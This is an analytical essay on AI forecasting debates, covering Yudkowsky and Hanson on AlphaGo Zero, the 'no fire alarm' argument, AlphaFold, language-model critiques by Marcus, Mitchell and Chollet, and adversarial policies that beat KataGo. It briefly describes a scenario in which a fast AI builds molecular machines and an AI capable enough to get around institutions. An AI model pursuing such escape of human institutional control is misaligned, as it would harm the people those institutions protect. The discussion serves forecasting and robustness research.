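In October 2017, Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* counted DeepMind's new Go program, AlphaGo Zero, as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Go players had spent centuries developing openings and tactics and teaching them to children. DeepMind discarded all of this knowledge, and the program played better. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be arguing that accumulated knowledge of this kind would stop an AI from improving quickly in many fields at once.

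DeepMind also did this alone and with a simple design. In Hanson's view, adapting AI to a new field takes many components from many companies, which keeps any one laboratory from getting far ahead. AlphaGo Zero used one neural network and a search procedure, with no handcrafted features. Yudkowsky thought that if nobody else could build it, the reason was either Google's special chips or DeepMind's skill at using ideas that were already public.

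He also stressed how quickly Go programs improved. In about two years, they went from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far above any human. In the debate, he had mostly argued that fast gains would come from self-improvement. But people achieved this gain just by improving and simplifying a design, so a sudden rise might not need self-improvement.

Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI" and that humans have something that makes them much more general. But if AI progress had to be slow, specific to one field and dependent on a large market, he would have expected to see that pattern in systems without this human advantage, and progress in Go looked nothing like that. He also admitted that he hadn't predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He took the loss as a sign that the truth lay even further from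 Hanson's position than his own did. That is a fair inference, but the loss also means that his theory had not led him to the right prediction about Go.

Yudkowsky's comparison between three days of training and centuries of human play measures learning by time rather than by games played. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in those three days, which would take a person playing a thousand games a year 4,900 years, so the program learned quickly by the clock but slowly per game. Few real-world problems allow practice at that speed. Experiments in biology, for example, cannot be sped up to match. Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection, suggesting Hanson might say that the real world, unlike Go, contains many facts that even a very fast mind cannot pick up quickly. Yudkowsky answered that people should write this down as an assumption on which the survival of the world depends, and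 look out for evidence against it.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson praised the achievement but disputed what it was evidence about. He agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's. The issue he saw was whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world combined, across a range of tasks about as broad as the economy. AI had often progressed rapidly in narrow fields, but its average progress across all fields had been slow, and he had estimated that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

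He placed AlphaGo Zero in a long line of simple, general tools. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression predicts better than people can, using a method as simple as inverting a matrix. Such tools are superhuman at particular tasks in many fields, but all of them together had come nowhere near general intelligence. He saw no reason to think AlphaGo Zero was the last tool needed to get there, or even close to the last.

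Most software solves problems by combining many simple tools, and programmers' main difficulty is managing the complexity of the combinations. Hanson accepted that architecture can matter a lot within a single tool. When he said that architecture was not the key to AGI, he meant that in a large system it matters less than the mass of detail. For Yudkowsky to be right, there would have to be a last simple tool, after which a few fairly obvious combinations could do nearly every job in the economy. The team that found it might have an enormous lead. Hanson disagreed, though he granted that neither view could easily be proven wrong. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that are already both strong and broad, such as the human brain, and that one capable program built around one tool could provide little evidence either way.

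A commenter agreed that AlphaGo Zero's result was not conclusive but objected that Hanson was treating it as almost no evidence. Earlier programs had captured the structure of chess or Go with a complicated combination of parts. AlphaGo Zero did better without those parts, so one good tool had replaced the combination on this problem. Hanson replied that he saw this as the difference between having N simple general tools and having N+1. The commenter suggested that this tool gave a bigger advantage over a wider range of tasks than earlier ones had, but Hanson simply disagreed.

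He explained himself better with an analogy. A big terrorist attack is some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, but every day without one is evidence that they are becoming rarer, and over the whole record the two may cancel out. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that researchers find a tool as important as AlphaGo Zero either every five years on average or every ten, and that the finds come at random. A find is twice as likely at any moment under the faster rate, so it doubles the odds in favour of that rate. Each year without a find multiplies the odds by e^(−0.2) / e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. After seven quiet years and one find, the original odds have changed by a factor of

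2 × e^(−0.7) ≈ 0.99

Someone who had kept count throughout would have learned almost nothing about the rate.

This is a good answer to anyone who claims that big tools are arriving more often, but the commenter was talking about what kind of tool AlphaGo Zero was. Counting tools can't show whether the new ones replace complicated combinations or are just added to them. Another commenter proposed a more useful test, saying that two things would move them towards Yudkowsky's view: a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, or long-run data showing AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson called this a reasonable statement of the most relevant evidence. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists other things that could influence him, including examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system, and data on the automation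 of American jobs.

### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky also argued, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), that no milestone would ever show people that AGI was near. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough, and a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. The students didn't want to look panicky, so they hid their alarm while they checked one another's reactions, and everyone saw calm faces.

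On this account, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. People respond to the alarm because they know everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

An AI result can't settle how soon AGI will arrive, because people can always dispute what the result means. The first impressive tasks that AI masters tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Some had thought that a chess champion would need something approaching general intelligence, and they mostly learned from Deep Blue that it didn't. AlphaGo looked different to Yudkowsky because it applied fairly general methods to Go, and he changed his views considerably. But he still could not say whether a computer Go champion means AGI within ten years, because he had not watched the same events happen on a thousand Earths.

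Yudkowsky's historical examples are of people who were close to success and did not know it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. These are selected cases, and inventors have surely made the opposite mistake too. Errors in both directions would still support Yudkowsky's claim that experts cannot judge how far off a breakthrough is, but they would not suggest that it is usually nearer than experts think.

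Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them. The other was a high score on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50 to 60%, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80 to 90%. A paper from within 44 days of the conference reported up to 70%. Yudkowsky noted that the prediction still held, but by a much smaller margin.

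One commenter compared forecasting AI progress to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected number of rolls remaining is 20. Yudkowsky similarly expected that after each AI breakthrough, people would still not know how many more they needed. The analogy fits only if forecasters cannot work out how many breakthroughs remain. Research builds on earlier results, while each die roll is independent of the ones before it, and a good account of what current systems lack would let forecasters estimate the remaining work better than the die roller can estimate the remaining rolls.

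In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, questions whether people need an alarm at all. She points out that climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons all became acceptable things to worry about without any single moment of alarm, and that most of the ways an alarm prompts people to act can also work gradually. This seems right, and it weakens the practical conclusion more than the forecast itself. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as abilities that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI systems have since achieved them, but most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent. Yudkowsky had imagined sceptics pointing out, shortly before AGI, that no AI could hold a sensible conversation. Chatbots can now do so, and people still disagree about how close AGI is.

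### Thresholds

Even if people see an AI improving, they may see little effect on the world until late. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects somewhat weaker systems to transform the world before extremely powerful ones arrive. In the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems will come first but doubts they will have nearly as much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could, but it was still useless as a power source.

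If each fission in a reactor causes k further fissions on average, one initial fission leads to this many in total, as long as k is below 1:

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

The total is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99, and unlimited when k reaches 1. Even if k rose steadily, someone watching only the output would see very little until k was nearly 1. Measuring k would give plenty of warning, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that Fermi, who knew everything about the project, saw it coming months ahead. So the argument depends on whether anyone knows what to measure in AI.

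Yudkowsky thinks the two AlphaFolds fit this pattern. The first foreshadowed the second, but only AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, written just after the 2020 contest, similarly describes the first AlphaFold's results as fast but within the usual range of academic progress, and the second's as very different. However, DeepMind had replaced the entire design in between, and accuracy itself rose sharply. The two systems are therefore better evidence that a new design can bring a large gain in two years than that a small gain can cross a threshold.

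Yudkowsky's other examples have the same ambiguity. AlphaGo contained little that was new but still broke the trend in Go, and chimpanzees have most of what the human brain has but far less than a tenth of our impact. Both examples show that a small change in design can have a large result, but not how much of that result came from a jump in ability and how much from the ability becoming good enough to be useful.

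Yudkowsky also thought in 2021 that neither version of AlphaFold had much affected the world outside the laboratory. People could already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic. This could be reassuring, because it means that institutions slow the effects of sudden advances. Yudkowsky instead expects economic growth to stay on trend until some AI is capable enough to get around the institutions, so growth would give no warning. AlphaFold is not evidence for one reading over the other, because it predicts protein structures and cannot get around institutions.

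### The protein-folding prediction

Yudkowsky (2021) presents AlphaFold 2 as confirming a prediction he says he had on record by 2008, that a superintelligence could solve protein folding. He says that sceptics asked how he knew the problem was solvable, and that a system far below superintelligence then solved it. He had expected it to be solvable partly because even human brains could contribute useful suggestions to searches for good protein configurations. He also reasoned that evolution could hardly have worked with proteins unless there was a lot of regularity in how they fold, and that such regularity can usually be exploited.

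The problem mattered to him because of a scenario Yudkowsky (2006) had drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In it, a fast-thinking AI designs custom proteins and uses them to build increasingly sophisticated molecular machines, perhaps within a week of solving protein folding.

A commenter objected that AlphaFold 2 had not entirely solved the problem, because it relies on related sequences from other species, and a protein invented from scratch has none. A reply went further and conceded that the scenario requires a system that starts with a chemical function and produces a protein that performs it in a wet environment full of other molecules, which AlphaFold 2 does not do.

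*A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* objects to the inference from evolution. Evolution kept the sequences that happened to fold, so its success is not evidence about proteins in general, and the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because an engineer can also stick to sequences that fold, and AlphaFold 2 did find exploitable regularities in natural proteins.

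The prediction was fairly safe because it had no date and assumed a superintelligence. AlphaFold 2 confirmed it but did not test whether Yudkowsky can tell when something will become possible. He has also said that in 2008 he considered structure prediction the hardest step between superintelligence and nanotechnology. A narrow program has since done most of that step for natural proteins, but the remaining steps have not followed. His own misjudgment supports his view that people are bad at judging which problems are hard.

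### How language models changed the argument

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the predictions in the old debate by comparing how surprised a believer in each view would have been by what followed.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI come before computer emulations of human brains? | Yes | Marginally less likely than not | Yudkowsky, slightly |
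| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one AI project help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge that people have accumulated? | Not much | Yes | Unclear, leaning to Hanson |

Yudkowsky's premise about human knowledge has held up worse than his other premises about AlphaGo Zero. Developers train language models on a large share of everything people have written, and DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II needed human games to get started. Go now looks like a special case, in which a perfect simulator could replace human experience.

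His premise about a single laboratory has also weakened. AI developers have largely settled on the transformer, as Hanson expected of a maturing technology, and an improvement to it can help with text, speech and images. Some commenters on the scorecard disagreed with the third row of the table, because two language models cannot readily exchange what they have learned and companies mostly train new models from scratch. But methods still spread, and several organisations had matched GPT-3 within two years.

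The evidence on speed is mixed. Yudkowsky once estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, but progress took vast amounts of computation. In 2021 he told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that AlphaZero and deep learning had shifted his views a lot. He thought Hanson's case for slow progress had failed earlier than he expected, and for the more boring reason that adding thousands of chips worked. This counts against Hanson, but it also makes a surprise less likely, because huge data centres take time to build and are much harder to hide than the basement project Yudkowsky used to imagine. Yudkowsky also said that year that AI might now stay at interesting levels short of superintelligence for a while before any foom.

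Of Hanson's premises, the one language models have weakened most is that broad ability requires a complex combination of tools. They largely pass the test he had called reasonable, since OpenAI kept nearly the same design from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and the new model could do far more. His estimate of centuries also looks much less plausible now that one model can improve in many fields at once. Yudkowsky has claimed that he argued for something like this in the debate, but the scorecard found only his claim that human-level AI would be broad, not that its design would be simple. The later gains also did not come from one or two deep insights. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, which is the kind of progress Hanson expected.

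Yudkowsky underestimated language models. He said in 2021 that GPT-3, unlike AlphaZero, did not scale with more computing power, and he expected an AGI to look more like MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. In another conversation with Ngo, he doubted that a much larger model of GPT's design would match people. He may still be right about that exact design, since later systems added other kinds of training. But models that reason in writing do improve with more computing power per answer, so language models now differ less from AlphaZero in this respect.

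Yudkowsky described GPT-3 and MuZero as general in a "weirdly shallow" way, covering more ground than a chimpanzee in some areas but with less depth. He also conceded to Christiano that large stacks of transformers might progress somewhat more gradually than human evolution did. The record of language models is a reason to expect more warning than there was with Go if AGI grows out of them, but it is much weaker evidence about how suddenly AGI will arrive if AGI needs the deeper generality that Yudkowsky thinks they lack.

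## The case that success on one task says little about general intelligence

Sceptics doubt that GPT-3 or AlphaGo Zero was a step towards general intelligence. Most accept that the results were impressive, but object that people who see a machine do something difficult credit it with the broader ability a person would need to do it. They therefore question both scaling-based forecasts, in which GPT-3 is a point on a curve that leads to general intelligence, and Yudkowsky's view that AlphaGo Zero is a sign of how abruptly AI could get there.

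### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research for decades, called one version of this mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he borrowed from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It is the belief that AI has been moving along a continuum towards intelligence since the earliest programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. A graph of the monkey's height would show it getting closer, but not that climbing could never get it there.

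The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, finds the same reasoning in claims that Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3 were steps towards something much bigger. Much of her evidence is historical. In 1958 the US Navy expected a simple neural network, the perceptron, to lead to a computer that could walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. Two years later Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, said that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In the 1980s companies invested in expert systems, which applied rules that specialists had written down. The systems often failed on unfamiliar cases, because the specialists also relied on common sense that they hadn't thought to include. Funding fell sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s.

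This record is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it can't show that a particular step leads nowhere. People know that climbing trees doesn't lead to the moon because they know how rockets work, and nobody has an equivalent theory of general intelligence. Without one, forecasters can still check whether a method keeps working as people try it on more kinds of task. Deep Blue's methods mostly stayed in chess, while language models work on far more kinds of task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly from Google DeepMind, lists tasks that the leading models can now do, though at great expense, including writing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But even this group, whose company builds such models, thinks current methods could reach their limits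 by the end of the decade, in which case they will have gone far without leading to general intelligence.

### Mitchell's other three fallacies

Mitchell's second fallacy is assuming that tasks people find hard are also hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts and intelligence tests long before they could see and move as well as a one-year-old. People underestimate the enormous amount of processing behind ordinary perception because they hardly notice it. DeepMind described Go as one of the most challenging domains, but Gary Marcus pointed out that charades would be much harder for an AI, because it requires acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

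If Moravec was right that computers often find easy what people find hard, and the reverse, then Go and protein structure prediction were always likely to be solved early, and solving them is weak evidence about other tasks. GPT-3 fits this argument less well, since people find conversation easy. In 2021 Mitchell listed conversational companions among the technologies that were proving harder to develop than expected, but ChatGPT was released the following year.

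Names can mislead people too. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized researchers who labelled part of a program UNDERSTAND and then believed that it understood something. He suggested they call it G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone. Mitchell sees the same problem in benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension". Models beat people on several of these, and headlines said computers were better readers, but a model can often find the right answers through statistical patterns in the questions. "Few-shot learner" may be misleading in the same way. One reply to Mitchell is that such shortcuts tend to be specific to one test. A model would need many shortcuts to do well on dozens of unrelated tests, so they become a less plausible explanation as the number of tests grows.

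The last fallacy Mitchell identifies is the idea that intelligence is all in the brain and could exist without a body. If she is right, estimates like Cotra's, which count only the brain's operations, leave out part of what makes people intelligent, and training on more text will not supply it. But people have written a great deal about the physical world, and a model might learn enough from that.

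### Common-sense tests of GPT-3

In August 2020, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in the MIT Technology Review article *GPT-3, Bloviator* that GPT-3 wrote fluently but had a poor grasp of reality. They published all 157 tests behind the article in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020).

In each test, GPT-3 had to continue a short text, usually the beginning of an everyday story. Continuing the stories required some knowledge of bodies, objects, social customs or where things were. There were about 80 distinct texts, and GPT-3 continued most of them twice, once at a setting that always picks the most likely text and once with some randomness. OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access, so Douglas Summers-Stay, an acquaintance who had it, ran the tests for them.

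In one story, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice, can't smell anything, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had written the test stories to be difficult and dropped those that AI Dungeon, a game that used a version of GPT-3, handled well. Their tests therefore show what kinds of mistakes GPT-3 made but not how often it made them.

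It is also hard to tell from a failed test whether a model lacks the relevant information. GPT-3 produces a likely continuation, and when a story mentions that someone can't smell their drink, the drink is usually dangerous. GPT-3 might therefore have completed a poisoning story even if its training had captured the facts about grape juice. That would make some of its successes doubtful too. With randomness turned off, it wrote that the drinker ended up in hospital in the tests with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant. Marcus and Davis marked all three answers correct, but GPT-3 may have been completing the same story each time.

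The framing of a question can affect how well GPT-3 answers it. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* describes putting some of Marcus's questions into a dialogue in which the physicist Stephen Hawking answers clearly and correctly. GPT-3 did well with this framing. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, found something similar with a sentence about someone who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, and speaks a language fluently. Marcus had wanted the answer "English", but a newer GPT-3 filled in "Spanish". Alexander thought Spanish was a sensible guess, because Americans don't usually tell each other that they speak fluent English. When he asked for the first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered "English".

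These results weaken the claim that GPT-3 lacked the knowledge, but they are less reassuring about its reliability, because users can't easily tell whether they have found the right framing unless they already know the answer.

The psychologist Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, admits that his intuitions about what large networks could do were wrong. But he argues that GPT-3 extrapolates text, whereas people use language to express and perceive intentions. He says this is why nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake them. People now use language models for both, so that evidence no longer holds, but this doesn't settle whether the models have or recognise intentions.

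### The reruns and the bet

In June 2022 Alexander tried some of Marcus's old prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and reported the results in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. He described a cycle in which critics show that a model fails at something trivial, a bigger model succeeds, and the critics find something slightly less trivial. Davis and Marcus (2022) responded by rerunning almost their whole set of prompts in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*. The following year *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* tested GPT-4 on the prompts Alexander had selected.

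| Rerun | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander, newer GPT-3 | 9 that GPT-2 had failed | 5 to 7 right, depending on strictness |
| Alexander, newer GPT-3 | 6 that GPT-3 had failed | 4 right, plus half credit for another |
| Davis and Marcus, newer GPT-3 | 80, including earlier successes | 40 successes, 32 failures, 8 flawed |
| GPT-4 | The 15 that Alexander had used | All right |

Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had retested only prompts that the older model had failed, so he could detect improvement but not decline. This is a serious problem when a model's answers are partly random, because even an unchanged model will pass some of its failed prompts on a second attempt. Davis and Marcus also found examples of decline. In 2020 GPT-3 had correctly worked out that six frogs, less two, plus three, makes seven, but the newer version answered five.

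On the larger set, the success rate rose only from 45% to 50%. If the tests were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about

√(0.25/157 + 0.25/80) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points, so the rise could easily be chance. Davis and Marcus did notice that the newer version gave fewer bizarre answers and wandered off the subject less.

GPT-4's perfect score is more convincing, but by then the prompts had been online for years and may have been in its training data. One commenter replied that the web pages mostly contained GPT-3's wrong answers, which would not obviously help GPT-4. Another altered a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Altering the prompts is the right kind of check, but two examples are too few.

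Alexander's bet was about AI-generated images, not GPT-3's text. In 2022, image generators often included everything in a description but combined it wrongly. For example, they put lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. A reader called Vitor thought fixing this would require something close to general intelligence. Alexander bet him $100 that by June 2025 the best generator would get at least three of five difficult descriptions completely right, with ten attempts at each.

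Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that the best model at the start got none of the five right. Alexander claimed victory after three months, but outside graders gave the new model only one out of five. In January 2024, they gave its successors two out of five. In June 2025, ChatGPT's GPT-4o got all five on the first try, and the judge declared Alexander the winner.

Marcus accepts nearly all of this but thinks it misses the point. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), he argued that developers may fix particular prompts while the general weakness remains, because the systems still have no model of the physical and social world. In his example, GPT-3 was asked when a cow that had died the day before would be alive again. It reasoned step by step and answered nine months. Davis posted more failures in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022) and described them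 as somewhat cherry-picked. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined the bet in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected them to find many.

Marcus and Alexander therefore disagree less about the facts than their exchanges suggest. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus also complained that Alexander had portrayed him as saying that GPT's failures "prove" statistical AI is a dead end. Alexander had said that Marcus might be right about a missing ingredient, but that the listed failures weren't evidence of it.

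*Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, which Marcus wrote after the bet, conceded that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered composition. Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw a stage with five characters, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. Within an hour he had half a dozen clear failures. Alexander had found a difficult prompt that GPT-4o also failed, and he compared this to a person trying to remember long instructions after hearing them once. But *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) reports that ChatGPT improved very substantially on an older set of tests with odd bodies and objects in the eight months to July 2025.

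More examples will not settle the disagreement. It would be more useful to measure how long a skilled critic takes to find a failure, which Marcus has come close to proposing. He expects failures to become much harder to find once AGI arrives, and in 2025 he predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. As of October 2026, that date is more than a year away.

### What DeepMind built into AlphaZero

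Marcus had a different complaint about AlphaZero. He argued in 2018 that its success depended on structure that DeepMind's publicity had played down. DeepMind had announced AlphaGo Zero in a paper whose title promised mastery of Go "without human knowledge", and described the program as starting "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats cognition as a function of four things:

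cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have a very simple a and no r or k, and would learn everything else from e. DeepMind's programs started with considerably more built in.

| Built-in structure | What it provides | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
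| Monte Carlo tree search | A procedure for considering moves and replies | Yes | Yes |
| The rules | Legal moves, their consequences and the winner | Yes | Yes |
| A representation of the board | Positions in a ready-made form, for one size of board | Yes | Yes |
| Convolutional layers | The assumption that a pattern means much the same anywhere on the board | Yes | Yes |
| Rotations and reflections | The fact that turning a Go board changes nothing | Yes | No |

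Marcus noted that even leaving out the last item took human knowledge, since somebody had to know that a chessboard lacks these symmetries.

DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games was closer to a blank slate than AlphaZero. It received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, and had no tree search. Marcus suspected, without direct evidence, that DeepMind had tried this program on Go and not reported the failure. If the program could not learn Go, AlphaZero's extra structure must explain part of its success. He concluded that AlphaZero's methods would probably work for other two-player games without chance or hidden information, and that nobody should assume much beyond that. AlphaZero would need retraining even to play on a different size of board or to try to lose.

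Later programs needed less of this structure. MuZero learned to predict the consequences of moves well enough to search without a simulator of the rules. Marcus had written that he would be astonished if a Go program without convolution or something like it could learn as well in a similar time. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, replaced the convolutional network in KataGo, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with a transformer, which has much weaker built-in assumptions about space. The new program reached professional level, but this doesn't show that it learned as efficiently as the convolutional version. Tree search has been harder to do without. KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player with its search turned off, but it learned to do so by imitating its own searches.

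GPT-3 is a bigger problem for Marcus's broader position. He had expected language understanding to require built-in operations on syntactic trees, the branching structures that linguists use to describe sentences. GPT-3 has no such operations, yet Marcus and Davis themselves called its output grammatical and even impressively idiomatic. Producing grammatical text evidently doesn't require them, though Marcus can still argue that understanding requires more structure, since he and Davis denied that GPT-3 understood what it wrote.

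The amount of work each new task requires matters more for timelines than whether AlphaZero was a blank slate. It is easy to supply the rules of shogi, but nobody could write down equivalent rules for most jobs.

### Skill and intelligence

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, put a similar objection in general terms in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. Developers can buy skill by building in knowledge or by giving a system unlimited practice, so a high level of skill alone is little evidence of intelligence. Without its weights and averages, his formula comes down to a ratio:

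intelligence ~ difficulty of generalizing / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play Go equally well, but one needs a thousand games and the other needs millions. If intelligence is measured by how efficiently a system learns, the first is far more intelligent. AlphaZero's enormous amount of practice therefore counts against it. Chollet designed ARC to measure this efficiency, using visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a new rule from a few examples. AI systems have since improved quickly on ARC.

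The ratio is difficult to apply to people. They learn new games quickly, but Marcus argues that evolution gave them a lot of useful machinery to start with, and nobody knows how to quantify it. Chollet tried to avoid this problem by using puzzles that require only knowledge nearly everyone has, such as how to count and recognise objects.

Chollet's distinction is also a limited objection to forecasts of transformative AI, because employers pay for skill regardless of how it was acquired. A developer can pay to train a system once and then copy its skill, which is impossible with a human employee. If a company could afford enough practice data for most kinds of work, AI systems that learn inefficiently might still transform the economy. Chollet's argument matters most for work that nobody can practise in advance, such as research on a new problem. A forecaster who expects AI to transform the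 world by automating science has to estimate how much scientific work is of this kind.

### A weak player that beats superhuman programs

Even in Go, unlimited practice produced less skill than it seemed to. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

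The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could give the network any position and see the output, but had no access to the parameters. It began with random play and would have lost every game against the full program, so Wang and colleagues started it against early, weak versions and moved it to stronger ones as it learned to win.

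The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing in such positions and trained another adversary. This one got KataGo to surround some of the adversary's stones with a large ring of KataGo's own, then captured the whole ring.

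| KataGo's search before each move | Second adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,048 games |
| 4,096 visits | 95.7% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

(A visit is one step of the search, roughly one position examined. The last result is against KataGo without the protection against early passing.)

By Wang and colleagues' estimate, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. In their headline result, it won more than 97% of games at superhuman settings, which on the Elo scale is a lead of about 600 points:

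400 × log₁₀(0.97 / 0.03) ≈ 604

By that calculation, the adversary is far better than KataGo. But it loses to amateurs, which implies that it is far worse than a professional, and KataGo beats professionals. No single set of ratings can fit all of these results. Human experts also learned the ring strategy and consistently beat several superhuman programs with it, without a computer's help.

The attack was unusual, and a human champion might also have exploitable habits if someone could play thousands of games against a copy of the champion that never learned. But people can easily defend against the ring strategy, and Tseng and colleagues write that a novice can be taught the defence. Nobody had designed KataGo to resist such attacks, though, so its developers might have been able to fix the weakness.

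Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of defending Go programs against such adversaries. KataGo's developer had already begun starting a small fraction of the program's practice games from ring positions. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary, but after further training that adversary won up to 92% of games with a slight variation of its strategy. When the developer added more ring positions, another adversary won 56% of games against the new version at 65,536 visits.

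The team then trained the adversary and KataGo in turn for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat every earlier adversary, but a new one, which used less than 5% as much computation as the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits, again by capturing a ring. Longer searches made the defended program harder to beat, so the training did help. The version with a transformer also lost to ring attacks, which ruled out convolution as the cause.

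These results are much better evidence for Marcus's view of repaired failures than his own examples. Tseng and colleagues could repair a known weakness and then search systematically for others, and they kept finding variations that look almost the same to a person. The programs had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. Language models may not fail for the same reason, because they learn in a very different way.

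"Superhuman" in Go therefore means that a program beats people who play in the usual ways. Average performance of this kind is enough for many uses, such as predicting protein structures with AlphaFold, but people who want to get past an automated security system will look for its weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness in Go programs, since a program that only plays copies of itself has little reason to explore strategies that neither side uses. Learning without human games made AlphaZero's method look general, but it may also have left the programs with a mistake that an amateur would not make.

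## Whether the results ran ahead of the trend

Paul Christiano, who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, thinks that important technologies improve steadily once many people invest in them, and that surprises come mostly in fields that had received little effort. On this view, forecasters can learn a lot by extending trends in AI, and we should see plenty of change before AI transforms the world. If Yudkowsky is right that AI's abilities jump, the trends could break at any time. The three milestones offer a partial test, because we can ask how many years of ordinary progress each was worth.

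### The case for steady progress

Christiano starts from the common-sense idea that if somebody can build a valuable machine this year, somebody could probably have built a slightly worse one last year that was nearly as valuable. He therefore expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, according to Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Output now takes about 25 years to double. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

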